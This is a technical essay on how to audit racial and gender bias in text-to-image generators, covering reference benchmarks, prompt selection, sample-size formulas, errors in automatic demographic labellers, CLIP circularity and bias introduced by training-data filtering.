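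Labour statistics are the natural benchmark for pictures meant to mirror the workforce. They are public, and an audit that uses them treats overrepresentation as an error just as much as underrepresentation. But they reflect past exclusion, which then becomes part of the benchmark. They also differ between countries and don't exist for prompts such as "a happy person".

Population shares avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on who got hired and they work for prompts that name no job. They also suit a school or public body that wants its pictures to resemble the people it serves. But choosing the population is difficult, since a mix that matches the United States would contain far too few Asian people to match the world.

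The choice of reference can change whether a pipeline passes the audit. About 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black, compared with about 13 per cent of the US population, and equal shares among four racial categories would mean 25 per cent. If an auditor tolerates a deviation of five percentage points, a pipeline that shows 5 Black lawyers in 100 passes only against labour statistics, one that shows 13 passes only against population shares, and one that shows 25 passes only against equal shares.

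Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, use more than one kind of reference. Their prompts mention no race but contain something that correlates with it: an occupation, a place or a surname. US courts have long accepted such proxies as evidence of discrimination. The researchers chose 50 examples of each kind, generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three generators, and compared the results with US census data on workers, residents and surnames. They measured the difference by total variation distance:

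$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of group $x$ in the pictures and $Q(x)$ is its share in the reference. A TVD of 0.31 means that 31 per cent of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group for the two to match. I roughly calculate that chance alone would give a generator that followed the US population mix exactly an average TVD of about 0.06 in samples of 100 pictures.

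The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Stable Diffusion did worst partly because it drew many Asian people, which Mucher and colleagues note is closer to the world's population. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. Imagen had a much better average, but the classifier labelled the person Black in only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures. Imagen never reached the census share of Black people for prompts where that share was above 5 per cent. A single average distance is therefore a poor substitute for reporting each group's share.

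To give a pass or fail result, an audit needs a tolerance as well as a reference. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which is defined only by an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also includes how far a system may deviate from that ideal. They recommend fixing the threshold in advance and allowing for uncertainty in the measurement.

### Choosing the prompts

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The audit used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, each followed by the word "photorealistic". It generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all, with default settings and no fixed seeds. An automated classifier then labelled the faces, with these results:

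| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

An auditor who tested only the word "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image 1.5 favours women. The classifier also labelled about 96 per cent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 per cent of those in GPT's as white, far above the white share of the US or world population. Both results apply to particular versions of the models, and OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.

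Results from short template prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" are easy to compare across models, but they don't reliably predict results from fuller prompts. Dai and colleagues generated images of 246 subjects, using both a template and a scene for each. The direction and strength of the stereotype differed between the two versions about twice as much as chance would explain. Some scenes contained hints about the person, but a difference remained among the 86 subjects whose scenes had none. Longer prompts can also reduce bias because, as *MineTheGap* (2025) points out, a more specific prompt leaves less for the model to fill in. The best source of prompts is probably a sample of what the product's users type.

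An audit should also include prompts that ask for the less stereotypical option, because users can't always override a model's default by asking explicitly. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene: a neutral one that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. In scenes where Qwen-Image had shown the stereotype in all three pictures from the neutral prompt, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 per cent of the time and requests for the opposite only 54 per cent. When the researchers asked for a woman working as a mover, every picture showed a man.

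Auditors who select prompts because they look biased need to retest them with new seeds. Dai and colleagues built their benchmark from scenes that had leaned towards a stereotype in a first round. By one judge's scores, 87 per cent of a sample of these scenes leaned that way in the first round, but only 61 per cent did with new seeds, so some had entered the benchmark by chance. Because the scenes were chosen for their bias, the benchmark's overall rates don't apply to prompts in general.

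### Context and format

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stereotype weakens when a person appears outside work. They wrote 1,656 prompts covering 92 occupations, with no setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one, and generated 66,240 pictures with four models. Some gender stereotypes barely changed with the setting. Across all settings, 98 to 100 per cent of dancers were women and 97 to 100 per cent of carpenters were men, depending on the model. Lighting, composition and framing changed more.

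This seems to conflict with the finding that scenes and templates differ, but an occupation already almost entirely male or female leaves little room for change, and the scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench* covered many weaker associations. An auditor can't assume either result for a new pipeline and should include at least a few prompts that place the doctor outside the hospital.

The format of the picture also makes a difference. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describing two people without saying which of them had a certain trait or suffered a certain outcome. In one, a truck driver and an optometrist are asked to help with an event, and one of them fails to. The researchers requested a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic for each prompt, and judged by hand whether each result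 followed the stereotype, went against it or stayed neutral.

Across four commercial models, 25.9 per cent of photos followed the stereotype, compared with 35.5 per cent of storyboards and about 44 per cent of comics. Bias was on average 7.2 percentage points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones. The stories also added other stereotypes. In them, the truck driver failed to help because of incompetence, while the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule.

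The increase reflects a drop in neutral pictures rather than a stronger lean towards stereotypes in comics. A photo can leave open who failed, but a story usually has to show it. In the published figures, about 62 per cent of the photos were neutral, compared with only 18 per cent of the comics. Pictures that went against the stereotype must therefore have risen from about 12 to 38 per cent, a larger increase than for stereotypical ones. Among pictures that weren't neutral, the stereotypical share fell from about 69 to 54 per cent. Users still see more stereotypes in comics, so a product that makes comics needs to be tested on them, but the auditor should report how many pictures follow the stereotype, go against it or are neutral.

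A model can also produce neutral results because it fails to follow prompts. Two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6 per cent of the time, largely for this reason. An audit that ranked models only by low bias scores would have put them first.

### How many pictures

If half of $n$ pictures show women, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

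With 100 pictures, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a measured share of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share of 40 to 60 per cent. With 400 pictures, as in Balestri's audit, the margin is about 5 points. Earlier audits have often used fewer. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 50 because earlier work had used that number and the computation stayed fast. With 50 pictures, the margin is about 14 points.

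Comparing two pipelines, or one pipeline before and after a correction, takes many more pictures, because both shares are uncertain. For true shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For 50 and 45 per cent:

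$$n = \frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.2475)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

The comparison therefore needs about 3,120 pictures in total. Detecting a 10-point difference, between 50 and 40 per cent, takes only about 385 pictures in each arm. Comparing one pipeline with a fixed reference also takes fewer pictures, about 780 to distinguish 45 per cent from a target of 50. Reusing seeds can reduce these numbers if pictures from the same seed tend to show the same kind of person in both arms.

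### Why results need grouping by prompt

These formulas assume that all the pictures come from one prompt, or from a fixed mix of prompts that the audit is meant to measure. An auditor who wants to generalise to other prompts has to treat the prompts as the sample.

GPT Image 1.5 drew women in 29.4 per cent of its 1,600 pictures. If the pictures are treated as independent observations, the margin of error is about 2 points. But the shares for the four prompts range from 0.8 to 72.5 per cent, and a standard calculation from those four values gives a margin of about 52 points. Balestri's audit therefore measures each of its four prompts well but gives a very imprecise estimate for neutral prompts in general. If other prompts vary as much, dividing the same number of pictures among 160 prompts, ten for each, would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

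The audit by Mucher and colleagues has the same problem. They give a 95 per cent interval of 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux Schnell's average distance from the census. This interval probably reflects only the chance variation between pictures. Judging by the spread they report, an interval that also allowed for the choice of prompts would run from about 0.28 to 0.34.

Pooling can also hide bias altogether. If every carpenter is a man and every dancer is a woman, pooling equal numbers of each gives a 50/50 split. In a less obvious case from *ContextBias*, Kolli and colleagues scored how concentrated an attribute is, from 0 when all its values are equally common to 1 when only one value appears. When they pooled the occupations, the average score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they scored each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.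 The unrelated settings had made different occupations look more alike without making the typical occupation more uniform.

It is safest to report the share for every prompt as well as the average. Dai and colleagues put an interval around the average by repeatedly resampling their scenes with replacement, keeping all the pictures of each scene together. Kolli and colleagues do the same with occupations. This method works only with a reasonable number of prompts, and four is too few.

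Testing every prompt separately risks false alarms. With 150 prompts and a 5 per cent threshold, seven or eight would look biased by chance even if none were. Alvero and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. The simplest such method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.033 per cent for each prompt. Meeting that threshold takes more pictures per prompt, so it makes sense to name the few most important prompts in advance and spend most of the budget on them.

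## Checking the labels given to people in the images

Few auditors can sort thousands of pictures by hand, so an audit that counts the women and men in them usually relies on a model to label them. This model adds another component to those the audit is testing, because the reported demographic shares are shares of the model's labels. Generating more pictures doesn't correct labelling errors. A labeller that marks one woman in seven as a man will do so in 400 pictures or 40,000, and the larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain.

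### Whether there is anything to get right

Luccioni and colleagues point out that a doctor in a generated image has no gender or ethnicity for the labeller to discover. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) goes further and holds that nobody can infer race or ethnicity from any image. On that view, an audit that reports 62 per cent white people has measured a property the images don't have.

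Auditors usually defend these labels by saying that they measure perception. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) compares synthetic faces with the Venus de Milo, which viewers see as a woman although it is marble. Perception is reasonable to measure because stereotypes reach people through what they perceive. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) agrees that a generated picture can only have a perceived gender, since there is no real person for the label to insult and nobody has the authority to overrule it. But it objects that labelling such pictures still reinforces gender norms and makes it seem normal to predict gender from looks.

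When auditors settle for labelling how people are perceived, a labeller's accuracy means its agreement with a particular panel of people, and another panel might perceive the same faces differently. The "true share" of women is then the share that the panel would count, so auditors have to report who was on it.

### Human raters and their substitutes

Human raters come closest to what the audit is meant to measure, but they are slow and don't always agree. For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), seven raters labelled the gender of people in 200 pictures. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.948, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

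Raters can agree mainly because the pictures are easy to label. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), the three authors agreed easily, mostly because the generated workers looked stereotypical. They disagreed more about pictures from FLUX, the more diverse of the two generators, so a less biased pipeline may be harder to label. Race is harder to label than gender. Two people labelled 600 pictures for *EquiSteer* (2026), and on race they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best model's labels.

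Face-attribute classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace are networks trained on labelled photographs. They are fast and consistent, but they must assign every face to a group from a fixed list, and their accuracy depends on generated faces resembling the training photographs. The fixed list causes the most trouble with race. The classifier that Mucher and colleagues used labelled more pictures as Hispanic than either human rater did. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) dropped the Latino and Middle Eastern categories because classifiers often confuse them with others.

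In visual question answering, a vision-language model receives a picture and a question, such as whether the person is male, female or unclear. The model can use clothes and setting as well as the face, and the question can specify the main person in a crowd. The method assumes that the model will use all the answers offered. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) added "nonbinary" to the options for one such model, which then chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about 1 in 17,000. This low rate probably reflects how the model tends to answer more than what the pictures show.

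Some researchers combine labels from several models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) trained its classifiers on images that three vision-language models labelled the same way, and reports 97.2 per cent accuracy for gender and 87.4 per cent for race. Requiring agreement removes many mistakes, but it also removes ambiguous faces and can miss errors shared by models that learned from similar data.

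Labeling the images with CLIP is cheaper. The auditor compares each image's embedding with those of reference photographs of women and men, or of the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and assigns the gender of the closer match. This assumes that the two reference sets differ only in gender. If more of the women than the men are smiling in the reference photographs, a smile will count as evidence that a generated doctor is a woman.

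### Luccioni's clusters

Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid labels. They combined 17 options for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" to make 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 pictures from them. BLIP, a visual question answering model, turned each picture into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 24 regions by repeatedly merging the groups that were most alike. The researchers assigned each picture from their profession prompts to a region and checked which identity phrases were most common in that region's prompts.

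The largest region held 40.1 per cent of the profession pictures. Its most common identity phrases combined "Caucasian" or "White" with "man" or no gender. A region whose most common phrases were "woman" and "Black" held 2.7 per cent. The method can also compare generators. In the middle fifth of professions, where women hold 47.1 per cent of US jobs, regions featuring "woman" held 32.2 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.0 per cent from DALL-E 2.

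With clustering, nobody has to label individual faces, and gender and ethnicity are considered together instead of counted separately. But someone still has to interpret the regions, which reintroduces the categories. The regions also mix several phrases, so the 6.0 per cent is not a share of women and can be compared only roughly with labour statistics. In addition, the reference pictures come from the generators under audit. If a generator draws Black women in only one stereotyped way, a picture of a Black woman who doesn't fit the stereotype may be placed in another region. The clusters are better suited to comparing generators than to deciding whether one of them passes an audit.

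### How often labellers are wrong, and about whom

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the labeller for *BiasIG*, their benchmark of 47,040 prompts, against human annotators. Ten trained annotators of several ethnic backgrounds labelled the main person in 1,000 generated pictures, which covered all the sexes, races and age groups in the benchmark. CLIP matched their labels for sex in 87.2 per cent of pictures, for race in 71.4 per cent and for age in 37.9 per cent. InternVL, a vision-language model, matched them for sex in 100 per cent, for race in 74.3 per cent and for age in 82.1 per cent. Fine-tuning InternVL on FairFace's photographs raised agreement to 98.6 per cent for race and 95.2 per cent for age, and the fine-tuned model became the benchmark's labeller.

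These scores are high, but they pool all the groups and occupations. If the 1,000 pictures divide evenly, each combination of sex, race and age has about 42, and a labeller with an error rate of 7 per cent could still get all 42 right. The labeller also discards pictures that it repeatedly fails to read, which changes each group's measured share if those pictures show one group more than others. Luo and colleagues write that the labeller surpasses human consensus in ambiguous cases, but their test can't show this because it used the human labels as the standard.

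Separate figures for each group can look much worse. Balestri recalls the *Gender Shades* audit of 2018, in which commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on more than 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found a similar gap on generated faces. They asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for front photos of women and men of three races, 200 of each, and ran three classifiers on the cropped faces. The table gives the percentage whose label matched the gender in the prompt:

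| Classifier | Asian women | Black women | White women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 77.5% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 98.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

If DeepFace labelled the images, a pipeline that drew equal numbers of men and women would appear to draw 47 per cent women if everyone were white and 29 per cent if everyone were Black. An auditor could easily mistake this difference for a bias against Black women in the generator.

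Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report better results. They generated 1,832 faces with FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace labelled gender correctly for 99.7 per cent of the faces, CLIP for 99.9 per cent and DeepFace for 92.7 per cent. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If DeepFace again labelled nearly all the men correctly, it labelled about 85 per cent of the women correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent in the study by Doh and colleagues.

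Both studies treat the gender named in the prompt as the correct label, so if the generator drew a man when asked for a woman, a labeller that classified the image as a man would be marked wrong. That can't explain many of DeepFace's errors, since FairFace classified nearly all of the same faces as women. A more serious concern is that asking for a woman may produce more obvious signs of gender than "a photo of a doctor" does. If so, both studies understate the errors in an ordinary audit.

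### When CLIP labels its own work

A single audit can use CLIP to encode the prompt, score the images and label the people in them. The labels are then not an independent check, because a bias in CLIP affects both the output and its measurement.

CLIP's embeddings mix gender with occupation. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that for the prompt "doctor", CLIPScore rated pictures of male medical workers 0.02 higher on average than pictures of female ones. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), CLIP classified people in photographs by profession and labelled 78.2 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 per cent of the male doctors. If gender affects CLIP's occupation labels this much, its gender labels may well be affected by clothing such as a white coat.

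Suppose that a generator produces pictures of 50 men and 50 women as doctors, and that CLIP labels ten of the women as men. By CLIP's labels, 40 per cent of the doctors are women. The pipeline then scores the pictures with CLIP and keeps the higher-scoring half, which shows 25 men and 25 women. All ten mislabelled women are kept because their pictures lie closest to "doctor" in CLIP's embeddings. By CLIP's labels, only 15 of the 50 remaining doctors are women, or 30 per cent. Scoring seems to have reduced the share of women, although the true share is 50 per cent before and after.

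The same circularity can hide a real drop in the share of women. If the scorer instead rejects only those ten women, perhaps because ambiguous faces score badly, the true share of women falls from 50 to 44 per cent, while the share measured with CLIP rises from 40 to 44 per cent.

The problem arises just as much with models other than CLIP, such as when a study of a loop labels the pictures with the same model that describes them in the loop, or when a study of reward models labels them with a model related to the one it is testing. *Guidance Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in measuring quality. Stronger guidance raises most automatic scores, many of them based on CLIP, so a method can score higher just by strengthening the guidance.

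The damage from circularity depends on the pictures. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) used CLIP to label about 2,000 hand-checked faces from Stable Diffusion, and the labels were 98.7 per cent accurate on average. But the prompts, such as "A photo with the face of a person", named no occupation, so there was little chance for CLIP's association of doctors with men to affect the labels. The safest course is to use a labeller that plays no other part in the pipeline and to check some of its labels by hand, before and after the component under test.

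### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows how often the labeller is wrong, most of the error can be removed with a formula. Sensitivity is the fraction of women whom the labeller marks as women, and specificity is the fraction of men whom it marks as men. The pictures labelled as women are the women it got right plus the men it got wrong:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

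Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the labeller classifies 30 per cent of people as women and has a specificity of 0.95. If its sensitivity is 0.85, the true share of women is 0.25 / 0.80, or about 31 per cent, because the women it misses nearly balance the men it mislabels. If its sensitivity is 0.70, the true share is 0.25 / 0.65, or about 38 per cent.

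Teo and colleagues tested this correction on hand-labelled pictures. In one set of faces, 64.2 per cent were women. A classifier that recognised 80.1 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men put the share at 53.2 per cent, which would look nearly balanced, and the correction raised it to 63.6 per cent. The correction also helps when the labeller is accurate. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, CLIP counted 20.3 per cent women, while the corrected figure was 18.7 per cent and the hand count was 18.6 per cent. Teo and colleagues also point out that some published improvements from debiasing methods are smaller than the labelling errors they found. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) found, on tabular data, that the error from simply counting predicted labels changes linearly with the true disparity, and that adjusted estimates remove this trend.

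The formula also helps to judge audits that didn't use it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) labelled 8,100 pictures with DeepFace, reports 76.4 per cent men, and argues that only an implausibly large error could account for the skew. But Doh and colleagues found errors of about that size on faces from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, where DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of women and 99.6 per cent of men. Putting those rates into the formula raises the share of women from 23.6 to 46 per cent. The audit's small manual check, in which one author agreed with 48 of 50 labels, is a better defence. If DeepFace had missed half the women, about 11 disagreements would be likely, not 2. Still, 2 errors in 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent. The pictures therefore do skew towards men, but women could make up as much as 37 per cent of them.

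Correcting the share makes it less precise. With 400 pictures and an observed share of 30 per cent, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points before correction. The correction divides by 0.80 (the sensitivity of 0.85 plus the specificity of 0.95, minus 1), which widens the margin to 5.6 points. If the sensitivity and specificity are each estimated from only 100 hand-labelled pictures, the margin grows to about 7 points.

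The formula can also return a negative number. A labeller with a specificity of 0.95 labels 5 per cent of men as women on average, so if 3 per cent of carpenters are labelled as women, the corrected share is below zero. This suggests that the pipeline may draw no women carpenters. With several racial groups, the auditor needs a table of how often the labeller mistakes each group for each of the others, and solves one equation per group.

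### Why one pair of error rates is not enough

If the labeller's error rates are the same for two versions of a pipeline, its errors can shrink a difference between them but can't create one. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true rise of 10 points in the share of women appears as 8. If the error rates differ, identical shares can look different. Doh and colleagues' figures for DeepFace imply that a set of faces that is half women would appear to contain 26 per cent women if it came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 38 per cent if it came from version 3.5. An auditor would report that the newer generator is fairer when only the labeller's error rates had changed.

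Selection within a pipeline can do the same. In the invented example of the CLIP scorer, 40 of 50 women were recognised before selection (a sensitivity of 80 per cent) and 15 of 25 afterwards (60 per cent). Using the 80 per cent figure to correct the count after selection would give an estimate of 37.5 per cent women, although the true share is 50 per cent. So an auditor needs separate rates for the generator's full output, for the images the scorer keeps and for those the safety filter lets through.

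Error rates need to be measured separately for each occupation because occupation affects how people look in the images. *VisoGender* (2023) tested CLIP on photographs of people at work and found that it usually recognised women more reliably than men. The gap was especially large for accountants, architects, engineers and painters, but there was no gap for auditors, and CLIP recognised men more reliably in some medical specialisms. Expression can matter even more. On faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 68.7 per cent of women when the prompt said "happy" and 11.3 per cent when it said "unhappy". If a generator produced happy receptionists and unhappy judges, and half of each group were women, DeepFace might label about 34 per cent of the receptionists and 6 per cent of the judges as women. Age can have a similar effect. The attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women,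 Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) misclassified 24 per cent of middle-aged faces and 8 per cent of young ones, and prompts for angry people produced far more middle-aged faces.

*DefaultShift* (2026), which studies the default colours and backgrounds of objects, shows how to do such a check. Three people labelled each of 300 pictures from a generator and two accelerated versions of it. The automatic labeller was right about colour in 93.3 per cent of the original generator's pictures, and in 89.5 and 90.7 per cent of those from the faster versions. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the sample was so small that the test could have missed a 12-point drop in accuracy on one of the faster versions.

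Estimating the rates precisely takes a lot of hand labelling. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.85 to within 5 points requires about 200 pictures of women, and if only one carpenter in ten is a woman, someone has to look through about 2,000 pictures of carpenters to find that many. Asking the generator for female carpenters is quicker, but the women in those pictures may be unusually easy to recognise. For the few prompts that matter most, it may be less work to label every picture by hand instead of using the automatic labeller.

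## Auditing the text encoder and the data that trained it

The text encoder is the quickest component to test. Anyone who has its weights can compare the embeddings of a few hundred prompts in seconds, without generating an image. Predicting how the comparison will carry over to generated images is much harder, because the generator has also learned from its own training images and captions. It is therefore best to begin an audit with the training data, which can bias both components.

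### What the filters remove

Datasets such as LAION-5B begin as web images with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. Much alt-text is useless, so their builders used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each image with its text, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. This removed most pairs. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B and also used CLIP as their text encoder. CLIP could therefore influence a generated picture of a doctor both by selecting the training images and by encoding the prompt.

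In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection of web data, and kept the 30 per cent with the highest similarity. They then compared each group's pass rate, the fraction of its pairs that were kept. To assign pairs to groups, they searched the captions for identity words and ran Amazon's face classifier, Rekognition, on a sample of images, about 11,000 of which showed exactly one face.

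Those images included 42.1 per cent more men than women before filtering and 63.9 per cent more afterwards, so men's share rose from 59 to 62 per cent. A filter on training data follows the same odds rule as a filter on finished pictures, and this one multiplied the odds of men to women by about 1.15.

Some differences are larger than the overall figure suggests. Older women passed much less often than older men, while girls passed more often than boys. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English text passed 48 per cent of the time, and other Western languages generally did better than non-Western ones, as expected, since CLIP learned from English. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce tend to lose the largest share. The pattern has exceptions. When they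 grouped faces by their closeness to reference photographs in CLIP's embeddings, the faces closest to photographs of Black people passed most often and those closest to photographs of Asian people least often.

The filter also changed which words appear with which people. Captions containing "person" passed the filter more often if they mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman, and the same was true of captions containing "technology" or "career". A model trained on the filtered data therefore learns from captions that pair "person" with men more often than captions on the web do.

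These differences may not come from biases in CLIP, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text. Hong and colleagues also didn't train a generator on the data before and after filtering, so their figures describe only the data, not the images a generator trained on it would produce.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, that OpenAI trained in 2022 with identical settings. One was trained on the full dataset and the other on the data left after removing images that OpenAI's classifiers had flagged as sexual or violent. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced images of men almost exclusively. A likely cause is that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent.

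That can't be the whole explanation. If the word counts reflect the people in the images, the filter multiplied the ratio of men to women by 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09, which would turn an even split into 52 per cent men. For chief executives to go from mostly men to almost all men, either the filter must have removed a far larger share of women from images of chief executives than from the dataset as a whole, or the generator must have amplified the change. An auditor can check the first possibility by counting "woman" and "man" only in captions that also mention the profession.

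OpenAI suspected that web images show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers were biased. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* later named the same two causes.

To correct the skew, OpenAI left the flagged images out and gave the remaining ones different weights. It trained a further classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image then received the weight

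$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts in training as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1 per cent of their original values, and the retrained generator behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

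The correction removed only the bias that the filter had added. It aimed to match the unfiltered dataset, and a model trained on that dataset already produced mostly men for "a ceo". The correction could also do little for groups that the embeddings of a small CLIP model don't distinguish well, because the weighting classifier worked from those embeddings.

### How much of the gender bias the data explains

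In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost 200 million people in that dataset, so auditors can compare the data with the models directly. They labelled 42 per cent as men and 35 per cent as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Crime-related captions were more skewed. Men appeared with them 57 per cent more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often.

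The researchers then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and looked up the images whose captions contained each word. Among images that showed only women or only men, they calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the same word with women or men, and with the share of women in 100 pictures per word from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

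A straight line fitted to the gender shares in the data explained 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's gender lean, depending on which images of women and men Girrbach and colleagues used to probe it. For Stable Diffusion it explained 63 to 64 per cent. More flexible curves added only one to three percentage points. The researchers suggest that part of the unexplained variation comes from indirect associations, where a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear with it. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the words they studied with people who weren't white.

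"Explained" here refers to $R^2$, which measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women and by how much relative to other words, but not whether the lean is amplified. If every word with 60 per cent men in the data produced 90 per cent men in the pictures, and every word with 40 per cent produced 10 per cent, the line would fit perfectly even though the pictures were four times as far from an even split as the data.

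We also can't tell how much of the figure for Stable Diffusion is due to the generator and how much to its text encoder. The generator learned from subsets of LAION-5B, while OpenAI trained the encoder on a separate collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Both collections came from the web and probably contain similar stereotypes, so LAION's statistics would predict the pictures whichever component was responsible. A smaller problem is that InternVL3 labelled the generated pictures and also helped create the labels used to train the dataset's classifier. If it sometimes judged gender by clothing, the same mistakes would appear in the labels for both the dataset and the generated pictures, which would raise the correlation.

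### Comparing "nurse" with "male nurse"

The simplest test of an encoder compares a neutral prompt with gendered versions of it. Kuchlous, Li and Wang did this for twelve occupations in *Bias Begets Bias*. In CLIP, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.951 with "male nurse" and 0.973 with "female nurse". Both numbers look close to 1, and the gap is easier to judge as a distance. For two embeddings of length 1,

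$$\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\| = \sqrt{2-2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})}$$

so "nurse" lies about 0.31 from "male nurse" and 0.23 from "female nurse". The same conversion for some of the other occupations gives:

| Occupation | Cosine, male | Cosine, female | Distance, male | Distance, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
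| Teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Firefighters and nurses fit the stereotypes, but teachers have the same scores as doctors, and nine of the twelve occupations, including librarians, are closer to men. One likely reason is that adding "female" to a prompt moves the embedding further than adding "male" does, whatever the job. The gap between the two cosines averages 0.018 in favour of men and is only 0.015 for doctors, so "doctor" hardly leans towards men by that standard. Twelve occupations are a poor baseline, so an auditor should run the same test on words such as "person" and "adult" and report how far each occupation's gap differs from theirs.

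The length of a prompt also affects how much demographic words change its embedding. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added words for age, sex and race to 36,562 chest X-ray reports and passed them through the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The added words changed the embedding 2.8 times as much in the shortest quarter of the reports as in the longest quarter. An audit that compares a long, scenic prompt about a doctor with a two-word prompt about a nurse may therefore find less bias for the doctor merely because the prompt is longer.

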